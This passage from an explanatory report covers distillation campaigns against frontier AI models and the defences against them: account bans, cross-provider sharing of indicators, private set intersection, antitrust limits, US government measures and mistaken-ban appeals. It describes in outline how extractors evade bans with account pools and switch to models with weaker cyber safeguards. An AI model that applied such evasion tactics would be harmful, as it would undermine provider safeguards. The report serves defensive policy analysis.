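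MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. An operator that can do this can probably move its traffic to new accounts just as fast after a ban, if it has the accounts ready. The evidence is indirect, because MiniMax switched to get a better teacher model, not to recover from a ban.

These details are too imprecise to measure the effect of a ban. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours Alibaba needed, what the second pool cost, or whether it could carry as much traffic as the first. The ban may have halved the campaign if the second pool had half the capacity of the first, but it achieved much less if the second pool had plenty of unused capacity.

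Effective safeguards on one model can also push extractors to another company's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable's cyber capabilities and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

### Why the number of bans doesn't measure success

OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and OKDIARIO reports that the pace rose noticeably over the summer. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network. Some of these actions may be milder than bans, since The Tribune reports that OpenAI "banned or restricted" accounts in the July case.

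These counts don't show how many fraudulent accounts extractors still have. In a stable pool, the number of active accounts N is

N = λT,

where λ is the number opened per day and T is the average number of days each one lasts. Suppose operators open 20,000 accounts a week and the provider eventually bans them all. It then bans 20,000 a week whether it takes a day or a month to find each one. With one-day detection, about 2,900 are active at any time. With 30-day detection, about 86,000 are.

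The trend in bans is just as ambiguous. Bans can rise because detection improved or fraud increased, and they can fall because extractors gave up or learned to evade detection.

OpenAI wants extractors to get less data, pay more for it and collect it more slowly, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The company could measure progress more directly by tracking how many exchanges an account yields before a ban, what resellers charge, and how long a campaign takes to regain its former volume. Bans also don't stop developers from buying logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as one reason extraction is hard to stop.

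### Sharing what each company sees

Zhipu's cyber campaign shows why one company's records may not be enough. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public vulnerability data, had another American company's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Neither Anthropic nor the other American company could see the whole process in its own traffic.

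Extraction techniques also work against more than one provider. Extractors replayed encrypted reasoning in new conversations with both Claude and OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers got a related attack to work against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer launch it after the companies acknowledged their report. A warning from one provider could help the others in the same way.

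In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times carried the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI later shared its findings about the July campaign with the Forum and government channels, and in November it said it shares indicators of compromise with other model providers, according to Asianet Newsable.

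The companies haven't published what they exchange about distillation, but the fake dating apps give an idea of what they might share. Anthropic published the operators' domains, a network address and the technical names of two apps as indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack. It gave details about the app stores directly to Apple and Google, and told other AI companies how the operators had used their models. It published no such list for the distillation campaigns.

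An indicator shared by another company can be a good reason to investigate an account, but banning automatically on that basis is risky because a residential IP address may belong to an unrelated household a week later. Companies can also mistake a repeated report for independent evidence. For example, if Google flags an address because OpenAI reported it, OpenAI may count Google's flag as confirmation even though Google observed nothing itself.

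Cloud platforms and aggregators have information that the model provider lacks. The provider may see the text of a request while only the platform knows who paid for it. The third recommendation of the NSA, CISA and FBI is therefore to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. For example, a provider could send a platform the times and identifiers of suspicious requests, and the platform could check whether one customer sent them all.

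OpenAI worked with outside services in July to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI next plans to give versions of its models hosted by partners the same protections as its own products. An aggregator has less reason to help, because it earns money from the traffic and loses little if someone copies the model.

### Privacy and competition law

Card numbers, email addresses and prompts are personal data, and some belong to innocent customers. Replacing a card number with its hash doesn't protect it well. Someone who knows the six digits that identify the issuer has only a billion possible numbers to try, because the last digit is a checksum. A computer can hash them all in seconds and find the match.

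Private set intersection lets two companies find the cards they have both seen without revealing the rest. In one version, each company converts every card number x into an element H(x) of a mathematical group where nobody knows a fast way to recover exponents. The first company raises its elements to a secret power a, and the second raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. Since

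(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ,

a card on both lists produces the same final value. Neither company can check guesses against the other's list alone, because it lacks the other's secret power. No model provider appears to have said that it uses this method. It also finds only exact matches, so companies that wanted to compare slightly altered prompts would need something like MinHash, which reveals more.

Competition law also limits what AI companies can share with each other. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies are unsure how much they may share under existing antitrust guidance and want the government to clarify it. Exchanging a list of stolen cards should be fairly safe, because the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was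 unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging prices or plans for new models would be much riskier, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like an illegal boycott. The companies can reduce that risk by exchanging evidence and deciding separately whom to ban.

Lawyers disagree about whether cooperation between AI companies on security needs a new law. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, present a proposed bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

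The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raises a harder question in that debate, which is how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such an agreement would directly limit what customers can buy, whereas exchanging evidence of card fraud wouldn't. Miller's view therefore seems more persuasive for sharing fraud indicators than for agreements about releases.

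### What the US government has done

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office sent federal agencies a memorandum about distillation. The administration planned to give American AI companies intelligence about distillation campaigns, including the tactics used, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This could help providers identify who is behind a campaign, since intelligence agencies may know who runs a proxy network when a provider sees only false names. The administration also promised to help companies coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the extractors accountable. The State Department complained formally to Beijing.

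The three agencies recommended some of these measures in their September advisory, which companies are not required to follow. They advise companies to share intelligence, to detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and to alter answers for suspected extractors.

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considers the April measures reasonable but doubts they will stop the campaigns. He compares them to the ineffective steps the government took during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. Figures published since then support his doubts. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, after both the memorandum and the complaint to Beijing, in the largest extraction campaign it has measured. The campaign might have been even larger without the measures, but they don't seem to have deterred it much.

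Just Security argues that technical defences are only triage, because an extractor that gets caught faces no serious legal or commercial consequences. It proposes starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. To add a company, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company's activities threaten American security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it still requires evidence, so providers that keep good records of a campaign would make such a case easier.

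Zhipu's case suggests that listing alone wouldn't end the fraud. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic attributes to it over 3.4 million exchanges made in June and July 2026. The case is an imperfect test of whether listing deters fraud, because the listing was for different conduct and mainly limits Zhipu's access to American technology such as chips. Listed Chinese companies have also created new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted business.

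Sanctions on the proxy operators would address access more directly. Just Security proposes sanctioning them in a second stage, along with the executives and engineers involved, before full sanctions on the developers. An operator under sanctions would find it harder to use American payment and cloud companies, though it could try again through a new front company.

Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges. American law against unauthorised computer access may fit well, because the operators use fraudulent credentials. Trade-secret charges would raise the unsettled question of whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. Prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to court under either law, and a trial could force a provider to explain how it detected the fraud.

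Trump officials have threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. China has said it would respond with countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals a serious risk, which may explain why Washington would hesitate to impose sanctions.

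OpenAI also supports three bills on chip controls and AI, and Uren considers chip restrictions the government's most effective tool. These restrictions limit the computing power a developer has for training, but they don't close fraudulent accounts. Brockman has said that solving distillation is ultimately a technical question.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

Even accurate enforcement can affect many honest customers. If OpenAI acted against 20,000 accounts in a week and was right 98% of the time, 400 honest customers would lose some or all of their access. The 98% is hypothetical, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how many of their distillation bans were mistakes. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses human review as well as machine learning to identify extraction, which may prevent some errors.

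When a provider bans whole networks of accounts, each mistake affects more people. In the earlier example, 200 students open accounts in the same class and pay with the same kind of virtual card. A provider that wrongly treated those accounts as one fraudulent network could cut off all 200 students. It could reduce this risk by checking a sample of accounts from each group before banning the group.

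When an extractor uses a company's stolen API key, banning the company's account could shut down its product. The provider can revoke the key instead, which stops the thief and lets the company continue with a new one. The provider should also tell the company what happened, or the thief may steal the new key in the same way.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned customers appeal, but fraudsters can use the same process. Suppose half of the 400 honest customers appeal, along with 5% of the 19,600 fraudulent account holders. Reviewers then receive 200 honest appeals and 980 dishonest ones, and with nearly five false appeals for every true one, they may stop reading carefully. Explaining the ban would help an honest customer correct the mistake, but an extractor could use the explanation to learn which signal to change. Without revealing the signal, a provider could ask for evidence that is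 easier for a real business to produce than for a fraudster, such as invoices or a conversation with its staff.

European law gives some customers rights beyond the company's own process. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for human review of certain fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. A freelancer who depends on an account for work might qualify, but a company wouldn't, because the regulation protects only individuals.

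Winning an appeal may not be enough if the provider has already shared the customer's card or address with other companies as an indicator of fraud. The provider would also have to withdraw that indicator, or another provider could ban the same customer on evidence that the first no longer believes.
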